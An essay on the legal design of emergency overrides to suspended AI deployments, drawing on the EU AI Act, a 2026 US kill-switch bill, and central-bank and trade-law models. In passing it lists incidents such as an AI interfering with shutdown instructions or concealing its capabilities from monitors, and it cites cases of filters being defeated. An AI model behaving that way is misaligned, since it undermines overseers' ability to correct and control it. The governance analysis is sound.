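# Emergency overrides of suspended AI deployments: legal form, criteria and public reporting

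## What suspending an AI deployment means, and what overriding the suspension means

A suspension of an AI deployment, which many writers call a pause, is an order or decision that takes an AI system out of use, for all or some users, until certain conditions hold or someone ends the suspension. An emergency override is a further decision that lets some of those users keep running or restart the system while the suspension remains in force. Overrides address a problem with most general bans. A ban can suit nearly everyone it covers and still seriously harm a few users who depend on the banned thing, but officials who exempt those few may look biased or arbitrary. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes both sides of this problem.

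The question became practical in 2026, when governments and developers both suspended frontier models, the most capable AI systems at the time. In June, Anthropic disabled its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US export control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work with their strongest models.

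### An invented case

Suppose a national regulator suspends a general-purpose language model after testers find a way around its safeguards. The order covers all 400 organisations that use the model and stands until the developer has fixed the fault and the regulator has tested the fix. Within days, 24 organisations ask to keep using the model: 10 hospitals, 8 operators of power and water networks, and 6 commercial firms. The rest find a substitute or go without. The hospitals and network operators have built the model into work that they cannot quickly do another way, while the commercial firms mostly stand to lose money. This fictional case illustrates the differences between six terms that lawyers and officials often confuse.

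| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | An order or decision that takes an AI system out of use, wholly or for some users, until it ends | The regulator's order covers all 400 organisations |
| Lifting | The end of a suspension, because its conditions hold or because someone withdraws or annuls the order | The regulator tests the repair and ends the order, and all 400 may return |
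| Exemption | An exception written into the suspension from the start, which needs no later decision | The order leaves out hospitals, so the 10 hospitals never stop and never ask |
| Waiver | An official's written decision that a named case need not meet a rule | A standing rule bars any model that has failed a safety test, and an official excuses the 10 hospitals from it |
| Derogation | The term in European Union law for a permitted departure from a rule, usually temporary and on listed grounds | The 8 network operators start using the model before a compulsory check is complete |
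| Override | A decision that lets a suspended system run while the suspension remains in force | The regulator allows the 10 hospitals to run the model, and the order still binds the other 390 |

A suspension can be lifted even if the model is still unsafe. If a court annuls the regulator's order because the regulator skipped a hearing, all 400 organisations may use the model again, although its fault has not been fixed.

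Legal texts do not keep to these labels. ACUS noted that "waiver" and "exemption" have various meanings in agency practice, then defined a waiver as excusing someone under express authority from Congress and an exemption as doing so under implied authority. That distinction is about where the power comes from, but timing matters more to someone designing an override. The drafter of an exemption settles the outcome before anyone knows which users will suffer, whereas an override body decides only after someone requests an override. The override body may be an official, an agency, a court, a board or an assembly.

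*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets minimum safety practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that do not meet these practices, but pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a specific application after determining in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

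The waiver works as an override here, because without it the agency would have to switch the system off. But it overrides a general rule, which can apply even if no one has issued an order against that particular system. The pilot exemption partly resembles a system of individual permissions, because the chief AI officer must certify each pilot before it goes ahead.

The best-known derogation in AI law is not an override, though it resembles one. Under *Article 46* of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) may authorise specific high-risk AI systems before they have completed their conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must have exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural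 assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. The reason for the derogation, given in *Recital 130*, is that rapid availability of a new technology may be crucial to people's health and safety.

Article 46 concerns systems that are not yet in use. It allows an exception to the duty to complete an assessment, but does not mention orders that take a system out of use. The authority may still grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The 10 hospitals' request is harder to grant, because they want to run a model in which the regulator has already found a fault.

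### Who can suspend a deployment

The developer can suspend a deployment most directly. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can stop serving it without statutory authority, even if customers later bring claims under their contracts.

Regulators act under powers granted by a legislature. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, a national authority evaluates an AI system that presents a risk. If it finds a breach of the Act, it requires corrective action, up to withdrawal or recall. If the operator does not do enough, the authority takes provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it.

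A government department may use a law written with other goods in mind to suspend a system, as the US Department of Commerce did with export controls in June 2026. A court can also suspend a system in a case that someone else brings. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an Amsterdam court prohibited the company xAI and its chatbot Grok from generating or distributing sexual images of people stripped wholly or partially naked without their explicit permission. This order suspended only one function, but the court added a wider suspension that covered Grok's presence on the social media platform X.

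More than one suspension can also apply to the same deployment. According to *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, an opinion piece by Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who had not seen the order, the June order covered only foreign nationals' access, but the developer disabled the models for everyone. Overriding the government's order does not by itself restore access that the developer chose to cut off. If the developer in the invented case has shut down its servers, the 10 hospitals cannot use the system until the developer restarts the servers, even with the regulator's permission. Whoever drafts the override power has to decide whether to require the developer to do so.

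### Override or lifting

In a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, an appeals court did something close to overriding a suspension and, less than five months later, something close to lifting it. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and refused to stop when Amazon asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, issued a preliminary injunction, due to take effect on 17 March, barring Perplexity from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. On 16 March the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered it "temporarily stayed pending resolution of the motion for a stay pending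 appeal" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Stays of this kind kept the injunction from ever taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). On 4 August the same court vacated the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how computer-access law applies to AI agents.

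Comet users would have noticed no change on 4 August, since the assistant was free to shop on Amazon the day before and the day after. But Perplexity's legal position changed a good deal. Until that day, an injunction was in place that would have bound Perplexity as soon as the stay ended. Afterwards there was no injunction, and Amazon would have had to win a new one.

A stay is arguably not an override, because a stayed order has no force and so no suspension "remains in force". A stay acts on the whole order, so if a court stayed the regulator's order in the invented case, all 400 organisations could carry on, including the 376 that never asked. The Perplexity injunction, however, was directed at one company. For a single company, a stay and an override have much the same effect, because both let the use continue under a provisional permission, and the order can apply again if that permission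 ends.

The same act can therefore be an override or a lifting, depending on the law. Suppose the regulator writes to the 10 hospitals to say they may run the model again. If it made one order against the model, and the law allows it to authorise exceptions, the letter is an override. If the law instead requires a separate order for each user, there would be 400 orders, and the same letter would withdraw 10 of them, so it would count as 10 liftings rather than an override.

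The order might instead bind each user only until that user has installed an approved filter. The letter would then only confirm that the hospitals have installed it, and the suspension would already have ended for them under its own terms. The Amsterdam order has a similar end condition. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use Grok to generate illicit content, and that X faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if it does. Once xAI has fixed the fault, Grok can return to X without an override.

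The European Commission can also leave a model in use by accepting commitments from its provider. Before the Commission requests a measure under Article 93, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk and the provider offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The model then stays on the market under conditions, much as it would under an override, but without having been suspended first.

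Overriding a suspension differs from lifting it in how the ban can return. When an override lapses, the ban applies again at once, and the regulator doesn't have to prove anything new. The hospitals can keep using the model only if they obtain a renewal, which is a new decision to extend the override past its expiry date. If the suspension has been lifted, the regulator has to make a new order to reimpose the ban and will usually have to justify it afresh.

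The regulator could also exploit the line between the two. Instead of granting an override, it could declare that the version the hospitals run is a different product, which the order never covered. This is reclassification, which means relabelling a system so that the suspension no longer applies to it. Sometimes the new label is correct. OMB presumes that AI in certain listed categories is high-impact but lets agency officials determine in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition, for instance because nobody bases the decision mainly on the AI's output. But a regulator has an obvious motive to reclassify, since a new label may spare it the public justification, political blame or loss of standing that comes with an override. Reclassification may also damage the credibility of the suspension, which is the degree to which those bound by it expect it to hold until its conditions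 are satisfied. The 376 organisations that stopped without asking have some reason to care whether the hospitals resumed using the model through an override or a new label.

### Overruling an output, and switching a system off

In writing on AI, "override" often means that a person overrules a single output. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that their overseers can decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output. A doctor at one of the 10 hospitals who rejects the model's advice on a dose is doing this. The model remains in service, and no regulator hears of it. The two kinds of override have opposite effects, since the doctor limits the AI's effect on one patient while the override body allows an AI system to have effects that an order had stopped.

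Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interrupt a system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The button is a technical means, while a suspension is a legal condition, and either can exist without the other. An engineer may halt a model for an hour to fix a fault without anyone having suspended it. A hospital that has a copy of the model on its own servers may be under a suspension that no one can enforce remotely. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, separates the two by putting the duty to maintain a shutdown capability in one subsection and the government's power to order its use in another.

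An override has different technical requirements from a shutdown. To serve 10 hospitals and refuse 390 other organisations, the developer must be able to control access account by account. If it can only turn access on or off for all accounts at once, it cannot restore service to the hospitals without restoring it to everyone else.

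## Whether to allow an override at all

A legislature may decide that nobody should have the power to let a developer restore access during a suspension, even if the developer can do so account by account. The argument against overrides is that a developer has a strong reason to repair a faulty model if repair is its only way back to the market, but less reason to spend the money if it expects an emergency decision to bring its customers back anyway. The argument for overrides is that whoever drafts a suspension cannot foresee every hospital, water company or crisis it will affect.

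Economists have studied the same conflict in monetary policy since the late 1970s, as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. Their main result is that allowing an override can be better than forbidding it, provided that whoever uses it loses something by doing so.

### Lohmann's model of a costly override

Governments want low inflation, but at any given moment they can raise employment with a little unexpected inflation. Workers and firms know about this temptation, so they write higher inflation into their wage contracts, and the government gets the inflation without the extra jobs. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little when a severe shock throws people out of work.

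In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann kept the conservative banker and gave the government a power to overrule her at a cost. Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The government appoints the banker and fixes the cost of overruling her.
2. Wage-setters sign contracts based on the inflation they expect.
3. A shock hits the economy.
4. The banker chooses a policy.
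5. The government accepts that policy, or pays the cost and imposes its own.

In a simplified version of the algebra, let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that wage-setters expected, s the size of the shock, and y = π − πᵉ − s output relative to normal. The government wants to minimise the loss (y − k)² + aπ², where k is its over-ambitious output target and a measures its dislike of inflation. Once πᵉ and s are fixed, its preferred inflation rate is π* = (πᵉ + k + s)/(1 + a). The banker dislikes inflation more (b > a), so it prefers the lower rate (πᵉ + k + s)/(1 + b). Any rate π other than π* raises the government's loss by (1 + a)(π* − π)², so the government overrules the banker only if this increase exceeds the override cost c.

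The banker can work this out too. After a small shock, the two preferred rates are close, so she sets the rate she prefers. The gap widens as shocks get larger, until the government would gain by overruling her. From that point she gives way just enough to prevent it, setting inflation √(c/(1 + a)) below π*. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, calls this accommodation. In a crisis, policy moves towards the government's preferred rate, but the government never overrules the banker and so never incurs the cost of doing so.

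The best value of c, the loss the government takes when it overrules the banker, lies between zero and infinity. If c is zero, the government overrules the banker whenever it disagrees, so wage-setters expect the government's own inflation rate and appointing the banker achieves nothing. A small c lets the banker hold inflation slightly below what the government would choose. This does the government almost no harm, because inflation is still close to its preferred rate, and the benefit of lower expected inflation outweighs that harm. If c is infinite, the government can never overrule the banker, who underreacts even in a depression. Reducing c to a high but finite value changes policy only after the worst shocks, when underreaction does the most damage. Such shocks are rare, so wage-setters' expectations hardly change.

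In an AI suspension, the regulator corresponds to the banker and a minister with power to override corresponds to the government, while the developer, like the wage-setters, acts on what it expects. The comparison suggests that an unused override may still have an effect, because a regulator who knows that the minister could step in may write a more accommodating order. That effect is lost if one agency both suspends a model and grants overrides, as the regulator does in the invented case of the 10 hospitals, because an agency can't threaten to overrule itself. Any deterrent to granting overrides then has to come from outside the agency.

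In a later article, Lohmann explains where such penalties come from. She argues that a commitment holds if some audience will notice a breach and punish it. Voters can punish severely, but they don't follow the details closely and can't easily tell a justified breach from an unjustified one. Specialists can tell the difference but have less power to punish. Her example of a good arrangement is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which regularly missed its published target for the money supply and explained each miss to expert observers, without damage to its reputation. Ideally, overriding an AI suspension would likewise do little political harm to a minister with a good case and serious harm to one without. That depends on whether people outside government, such as hospital engineers and safety researchers, can see the reasons and judge them.

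### Escape clauses in trade agreements

The government in Lohmann's model cannot get rid of its central bank, but a government under enough pressure can abandon a commitment altogether. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) study this possibility in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asking why nearly all trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend its concessions without breaking the agreement.

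In their model, two countries set trade barriers each year. Both do best if both keep barriers low, but each is tempted to raise its own. The temptation, B, varies with pressure from domestic firms, and no government can predict next year's pressure. Without an escape clause, one breach ends cooperation for good. Cooperation then survives only if its future value, (P − N)·δ/(1 − δ), exceeds the largest possible B. Here P is the average yearly payoff from cooperation, N is the payoff without it, and δ is the weight that governments give to the next year relative to this one.

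Under an escape clause with a penalty k, a government complies while B is below k. When B is higher, it accepts the penalty, protects its industry for a while and then returns to the agreement. This works as long as k is no higher than a limit K, the penalty at which using the clause is no better than leaving for good. If k is above K, governments leave after a severe shock, and if it is too low, they use the clause constantly.

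The limit K adds a risk that Lohmann's model leaves out. If the override in the invented case is too burdensome, the regulator might keep the suspension in place despite the harm to the hospitals, as Lohmann's rigid banker would. But under public pressure it might instead withdraw the whole order, which would let all 400 organisations use a faulty model because 10 of them urgently needed it.

Trade law also offers officials an easier alternative to a formal escape clause. A country that uses the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade must compensate the exporters it harms or face retaliation. It owes no compensation if it instead accuses those exporters, under the antidumping rules, of selling at unfairly low prices. Rosendorff and Milner report that US industries or officials started 92 cases under the American escape clause from 1975 to 1990, and that 13 industries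 obtained protection. Countries worldwide had used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. These counts cover different places and periods, so they can't be compared directly, but they fit the prediction that governments favour the easier route. In an AI suspension that route is reclassification, so making an override harder to use may push regulators towards reclassifying instead.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since no one has to accept an obligation for every possible future. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, describe the same reluctance in currency policy, where the consequences of breaking a promise discourage governments from making strong ones. A regulator with no override may likewise hesitate to suspend a model. But the evidence for these claims is thin. Rosendorff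 and Milner offer a few facts consistent with their theory and leave systematic tests to others. They also mention agreements without escape clauses, such as the SALT treaties on nuclear arms, so flexibility is not always worth its drawbacks.

Another difficulty is that the 10 hospitals know better than the regulator how badly they need the model, and they have a reason to overstate it. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) examines a similar situation in agreements between governments, where each government knows its own political pressures better than its partners do.

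### How high the cost should be: an invented calculation

The following calculation shows how high an override cost might need to be. All its numbers are invented, and it assumes that a single override would bring back the developer's whole market.

Let x be the public benefit of resuming use during the suspension, minus the expected harm, and suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. The override body observes x and overrides if x exceeds c, the burden it bears from overriding. The chance of an override is therefore p = (10 − c)/20.

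A body with no cost would override whenever x was above zero. A body with cost c also refuses when x is between 0 and c, although overriding would benefit the public in those cases. The expected benefit forgone is the integral of x/20 from 0 to c, which is c²/40.

The developer must decide whether to repair the model before anyone knows x. Repair costs 7, and returning to the market is worth 10. If an override happens, customers return whether or not the developer has repaired the model, so the repair earns it nothing. It therefore repairs only if (1 − p)·10 exceeds 7, which requires p to be below 30% and c to be above 4.

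| Override cost c | Chance of override p | Developer's expected gain from repair | Does it repair at a cost of 7? | Expected emergency benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | 7 | No (it only breaks even) | 0.4 |
| 6 | 20% | 8 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 9 | 5% | 9.5 | Yes | 2.025 |
| 10 or more | 0% | 10 | Yes | 2.5 |

A cost of 6 is enough to make the developer repair the model, and it reduces the emergency benefit by 0.9. Raising the cost to 9 increases that loss to 2.025 and adds no repair, because the developer already repairs the model at 6. The higher cost does provide some insurance if nobody knows what repair will cost, because the developer will then repair the model as long as repair costs less than 9.5, rather than less than 8.

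The calculation assumes that the override body judges x correctly. Suppose it consistently overestimates the benefit by 3. With c at 6, it will override whenever the true x is above 3. The chance of an override rises from 20% to 35%, which lowers the developer's expected gain from repair to 6.5, and the developer no longer repairs. The calculation also assumes that the worst possible override does as much harm as the best one does good. Mistakes would matter even more if the possible harm were much greater than the possible benefit, as it is for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

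The calculation also leaves out lobbying. Rosendorff and Milner treat political pressure on governments as external, but a suspended developer can create it. It can persuade customers to complain, or encourage hospitals to build its model into emergency work so that a later suspension would do more harm. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to incidents with frontier models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect dependence on a model to grow as more users adopt it and use it for more sensitive work. High values of x would then become more common, and a cost that was sufficient one year might be too low the next.

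The burden on the override body may also be a loss to the public. With c at 6, that burden averages 1.2 per suspension (20% of 6), and the calculation counts none of it as harm. Leaving it out may be reasonable if the burden is political embarrassment for officials, but not if it is months of staff time.

The most important assumption is that an override restores the developer's whole market. If it instead restores only a share r of the developer's revenue, the developer repairs when (1 − pr)·10 exceeds 7. If all 400 customers pay the same, an override for the 10 hospitals restores only 2.5% of revenue, and the developer would gain 9.75 from repair even if it knew the override was coming. A narrow override therefore does little to weaken the developer's motive to repair, whatever it costs the body that grants it, and that cost then serves mainly as a safeguard against careless decisions.

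### Central banks that governments can overrule

Several countries have laws that resemble Lohmann's design. Under section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, the Treasurer (the finance minister) and the relevant board of the central bank must first try to settle a policy disagreement. If they fail, the board sends the Treasurer a written statement of its view. The Governor-General, who formally acts on ministers' advice, may then set the policy by order. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy. Each house of Parliament must receive the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement within 15 sitting days. The law sets no expiry date for the order.

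Canada's version is shorter and more specific. Under the Bank of Canada Act, as published by Justice Canada, the finance minister can give the bank's governor a written directive after consulting the governor and obtaining cabinet approval. The directive must have specific terms and apply for a specified period. The government publishes it immediately in the official gazette and puts it before Parliament within fifteen days.

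In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury direct monetary policy by order if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

New Zealand's government can change the central bank's goals instead of overruling a decision. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* allowed ministers to have the bank pursue different economic objectives for up to 12 months. The power remains in later legislation, which the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* adjusted.

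No Australian government has ever used section 11, according to the Australian Parliament's *Introduction* to a committee report on a bill that would have repealed most of the section. No Canadian, British or New Zealand government is known to have used its power either. Lohmann's model predicts this, but so do other explanations. The Australian Parliament's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* notes that in 1996 the government signed a joint statement recognising the bank's independence and stating its intention to respect it. A government that keeps such a promise would not use section 11 even if doing so would do it no harm. Chant's *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* found that in Canada, agreements, personal relations and individual values had shaped relations between bank and government in ways that are not evident from the law. Or perhaps no disagreement has been serious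 enough to prompt an override. Supporting Lohmann's explanation would require evidence that central banks softened their policy when an override became likely, which the absence of overrides doesn't provide.

Australia came close to removing its override power after an independent review of the bank recommended repeal. The Australian Parliament's *Views on the bill*, another chapter of the committee report, records the 2024 debate. Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, said that nobody had used the power, that similar countries had none, and that direct confrontation between ministers and the bank was unhealthy. He added that Parliament could still legislate to overrule the bank. A Treasury official named New Zealand among the places without an executive override, which is hard to reconcile with New Zealand's law unless he meant only the overruling of particular decisions. Canada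 and the United Kingdom also have comparable powers, so the argument from foreign practice was weak.

The review argued more persuasively that government interference in monetary policy elsewhere had led to higher inflation and worse economic results. But this finding does not distinguish informal pressure from a rare public order for which ministers accept responsibility. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, told the committee that repeal might make the bank less independent, because ministers without an open procedure could press board members in private. InvestorDaily reported that the Greens party succeeded in keeping the power. The Australian Parliament (2024) repealed only the first part of section 11, about keeping the government informed, and moved that duty elsewhere.

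Laws that let a government override its central bank on interest rates show that a government can hold such a power for decades without using it routinely. They are a weaker guide to AI suspensions, where users facing immediate harm would request the override. Interest-rate disputes usually leave time for a meeting and an exchange of letters, and a bad decision on rates is often easier to reverse than the release of dangerous information.

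### The case against any override

Some faults make even a narrow override unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional company whose model gives out dangerous biological information after outsiders learn to defeat its filters. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue misusing the model. In such a case, access for 10 hospitals could be nearly as dangerous as access for everyone. An override body that considered only the hospitals' honesty and medical need would miss this risk.

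Opponents can also argue that a power to make exceptions attracts requests. A developer with a well-connected customer may find it cheaper to help with that customer's application than to repair the model. Officials who have approved one application will find the next harder to refuse, particularly if it looks similar. Under a total ban on overrides, every applicant gets the same answer and officials don't have to argue over individual cases. The long record of emergency permits for banned pesticides offers one test of whether exceptions do attract requests in this way.

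However, such a ban would probably not hold in a real emergency. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), an article on how constitutional states respond to violent crises, the legal scholar Oren Gross argued that officials who face a catastrophe and have no lawful way to prevent it may act outside the law. He also argued that rules nobody follows at the worst moments lose respect at other times. In the same way, a regulator that had suspended an AI system might quietly stop enforcing its order against hospitals. No one would then record the decision or set conditions and an end date for it.

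Gross supports only half of the case for a statutory override. He feared that emergency powers written into law would spread into ordinary government. He preferred officials to break the rule when they thought it necessary, admit it openly, and let the public approve or punish them afterwards. This works badly for AI suspensions, because an official can't carry out the breach alone. The hospital has to run the model, and the developer usually has to serve it. Each might be liable if the public later disapproved, so their lawyers would probably advise them to refuse. A lawful override settles their legal position before they act.

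Witnesses in the Australian debate raised a milder version of the same concern. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the central bank, warned that a government without section 11 would respond to a crisis with "hastily put together legislation". The economist Steven Hamilton pointed to the 1930s, when the head of the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, refused to lend to the government and ministers had no way to overrule him. A legislature can always create an override later, but it would then write the rules under pressure, for applicants it already knew.

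Together, these arguments support a lawful override for most suspensions, but not for those caused by faults that attackers could exploit through any open account. Under those suspensions, even a hospital with a strong case should have to wait, unless it can run the model where outsiders can't reach it.

### Suspending less in the first place

A regulator can also reduce the need for overrides by imposing a narrower restriction than a full suspension. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction that a developer can apply after release, alone or in combination: blocking or approving particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They warn that a full shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to have severe consequences for users, and in some industries could lead to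 loss of life.

One of their fictional cases resembles that of the 10 hospitals. A company discovers that automated agents built on its model are running a political destabilisation campaign and stealing trade secrets, so it lowers each customer's hourly request limit. Emergency services and energy companies on a list made in advance keep their normal access. The company contacts safety-critical customers not on the list to discuss switching to other systems.

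Whoever writes the list of exempt users has to know in advance who depends on the model and for what. The list might include the 10 hospitals but omit the 8 operators of power and water networks, who would then need an override or a substitute. A suspension can be limited to certain functions only if the fault has clear boundaries. If testers have found that a model gives dangerous answers about chemistry, removing its chemistry functions may be enough, but if they don't know why it misbehaves, they can't be sure which functions are safe.

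Exemptions can also weaken the developer's motive to repair the model. In the earlier calculation, a graduated suspension that exempts the most urgent users might leave the benefit of resuming the remaining uses between −10 and 6. If the developer still gains 10 from a full return to the market, an override cost of just over 1.2 is enough to make it repair the model, compared with just over 4 without the exemption. But if the exempt users provide a fifth of the developer's revenue, a full return adds only 8 to what the developer already earns, and the override cost must again exceed 4.

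The 10 hospitals are 2.5% of customers and would make little difference to that sum, so a regulator could exempt them from the start without much weakening the developer's motive to make the repair. A government department that buys a fifth of the developer's output is a harder case, because exempting it from the start would let the developer keep that income however long the repair takes. Requiring the department to apply for an override would let the regulator make each extension depend on progress with the repair.

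## Choosing the legal form and the body that decides

A legislature that allows overrides must choose who will grant them. That choice largely determines how soon users get an answer and who can reverse it. In the invented case, the 10 hospitals might apply to the regulator that suspended the model, a minister above it, a court or parliament. If the suspension carries out a treaty, the treaty itself may also allow their government to set the suspension aside.

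| Legal form | Who decides | Likely speed | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver by the suspending official | The official or agency that made the order | Hours to days, since the agency already has the evidence | The agency, or a court if the waiver was unlawful |
| Decision by a higher authority | A minister, a president or a supranational body | Days if one person can decide, months if the law requires consultation | The same authority or its successor, or a court |
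| Court stay | A judge, when someone entitled to sue asks for it | Days to weeks | The same court or a higher one |
| Legislative vote | An elected assembly | Weeks or longer, unless the law sets a date for the vote | A later vote, or in some countries a court |
| Treaty clause | Usually the government that wants the exception | The treaty's notice period, often three or six months | Often nobody but that government |

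These speeds are rough estimates for urgent requests. A statute can speed up decisions by setting deadlines, but it must then specify what happens when one is missed. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, an overworked official can keep the hospitals waiting by doing nothing. Treating it as consent can return a faulty model to service without anyone having examined the request.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

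Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would let the secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order itself, since officials would have no direct access to its servers.

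The secretary may give such an order only after determining, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its capabilities from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. Events during structured testing don't count. The invented case would fall outside the bill because testers found the fault before it caused any incident.

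Suppose, though, that the fault did cause one, and that the secretary ordered the developer to stop serving the model at noon on a Monday. The developer would have until noon on Wednesday to petition the secretary to reconsider. The petition would not stay the order, so the model would remain off. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and if the following Monday passed without a decision, the petition would count as refused. The developer could also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order within 60 days of its being issued. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

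The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the incident, naming the company, the determination behind the order and each action ordered. But the bill doesn't set a number of days for this report, and it gives Congress no vote on the order. The text that Lieu and Moran introduced also doesn't create a separate power to override an order, and it doesn't specify when an order ends.

The 10 hospitals would fare badly under these rules. Only the company under the order can petition the secretary or, under the bill, go to the D.C. Circuit. The developer must notify users as far as practicable, but users have no right to reply. The hospitals' needs would reach the secretary through the developer, which would rather restore service to all 400 customers than to the hospitals alone.

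The secretary could still protect the hospitals by writing the order narrowly. The bill requires a response proportionate to the incident, and its list of possible actions includes suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use. When writing the technical rules for developers, the secretary must consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether dependent operations could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but the bill does not repeat that duty for individual orders.

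If the hospitals' need became clear only after the order, the secretary might grant the developer's petition in part, or claim that the power to make orders includes the power to amend them. Such an exception would rest on implied authority, and a developer facing fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an order would probably want firmer legal authority before reopening the hospitals' accounts. An express clause could let users apply, name the official who decides, and protect the developer from penalties for serving approved users.

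The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in January. If Congress runs out of time, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Lieu will be in the leadership of a Democratic House. Either way, there is still time to add an override clause.

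### Two routes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has one procedure for letting a system into use early and another for reviewing a national authority's decision to take one out of use. The two procedures work at very different speeds.

Under Article 46, the derogation described earlier, a national market surveillance authority can respond to a reasoned request by authorising a system within its own territory. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. The Commission reviews the authorisation if a member state objects, or if the Commission believes that it breaches EU law or that the authority was wrong to find the system compliant. It consults the national authority and the companies concerned, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it is not, the authority must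 withdraw it.

In an urgent case involving public security, or a specific and imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. A hospital has no such right under Article 46, however urgent its case. The duty to discard results would also be hard to apply in a hospital, where a doctor may already have treated a patient based on an output.

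Articles 79 to 81 deal with the opposite problem, a national restriction that may be wrong. The operator first has up to 15 working days to correct a breach, or less if other EU product law sets a shorter period. If it fails to do so, the authority imposes a provisional restriction and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified. An objection leads to consultation, and the Commission must decide within six months of the notification whether the restriction is justified. If it isn't, the member state must withdraw it. When the authority alleges a practice that the Act bans, the three-month period shrinks to 30 days and the six-month period to 60.

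The Commission decides whether the authority was right to act, and a finding that it was not lifts the restriction rather than overriding it. The procedure therefore does not help a hospital that urgently needs a model with a real fault, because the restriction is justified. A developer that encourages another country to object also takes a risk. If the Commission finds the restriction justified, every other member state must take appropriate measures against the system, so a suspension in one country can spread to all 27.

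Article 80 extends these powers to systems that their providers have classified as not high-risk. An authority that disagrees with the classification can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can restrict the system if the provider does not. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules also faces a fine. Article 80 therefore guards against reclassification by companies, but not against a regulator reclassifying a system to get around its own order.

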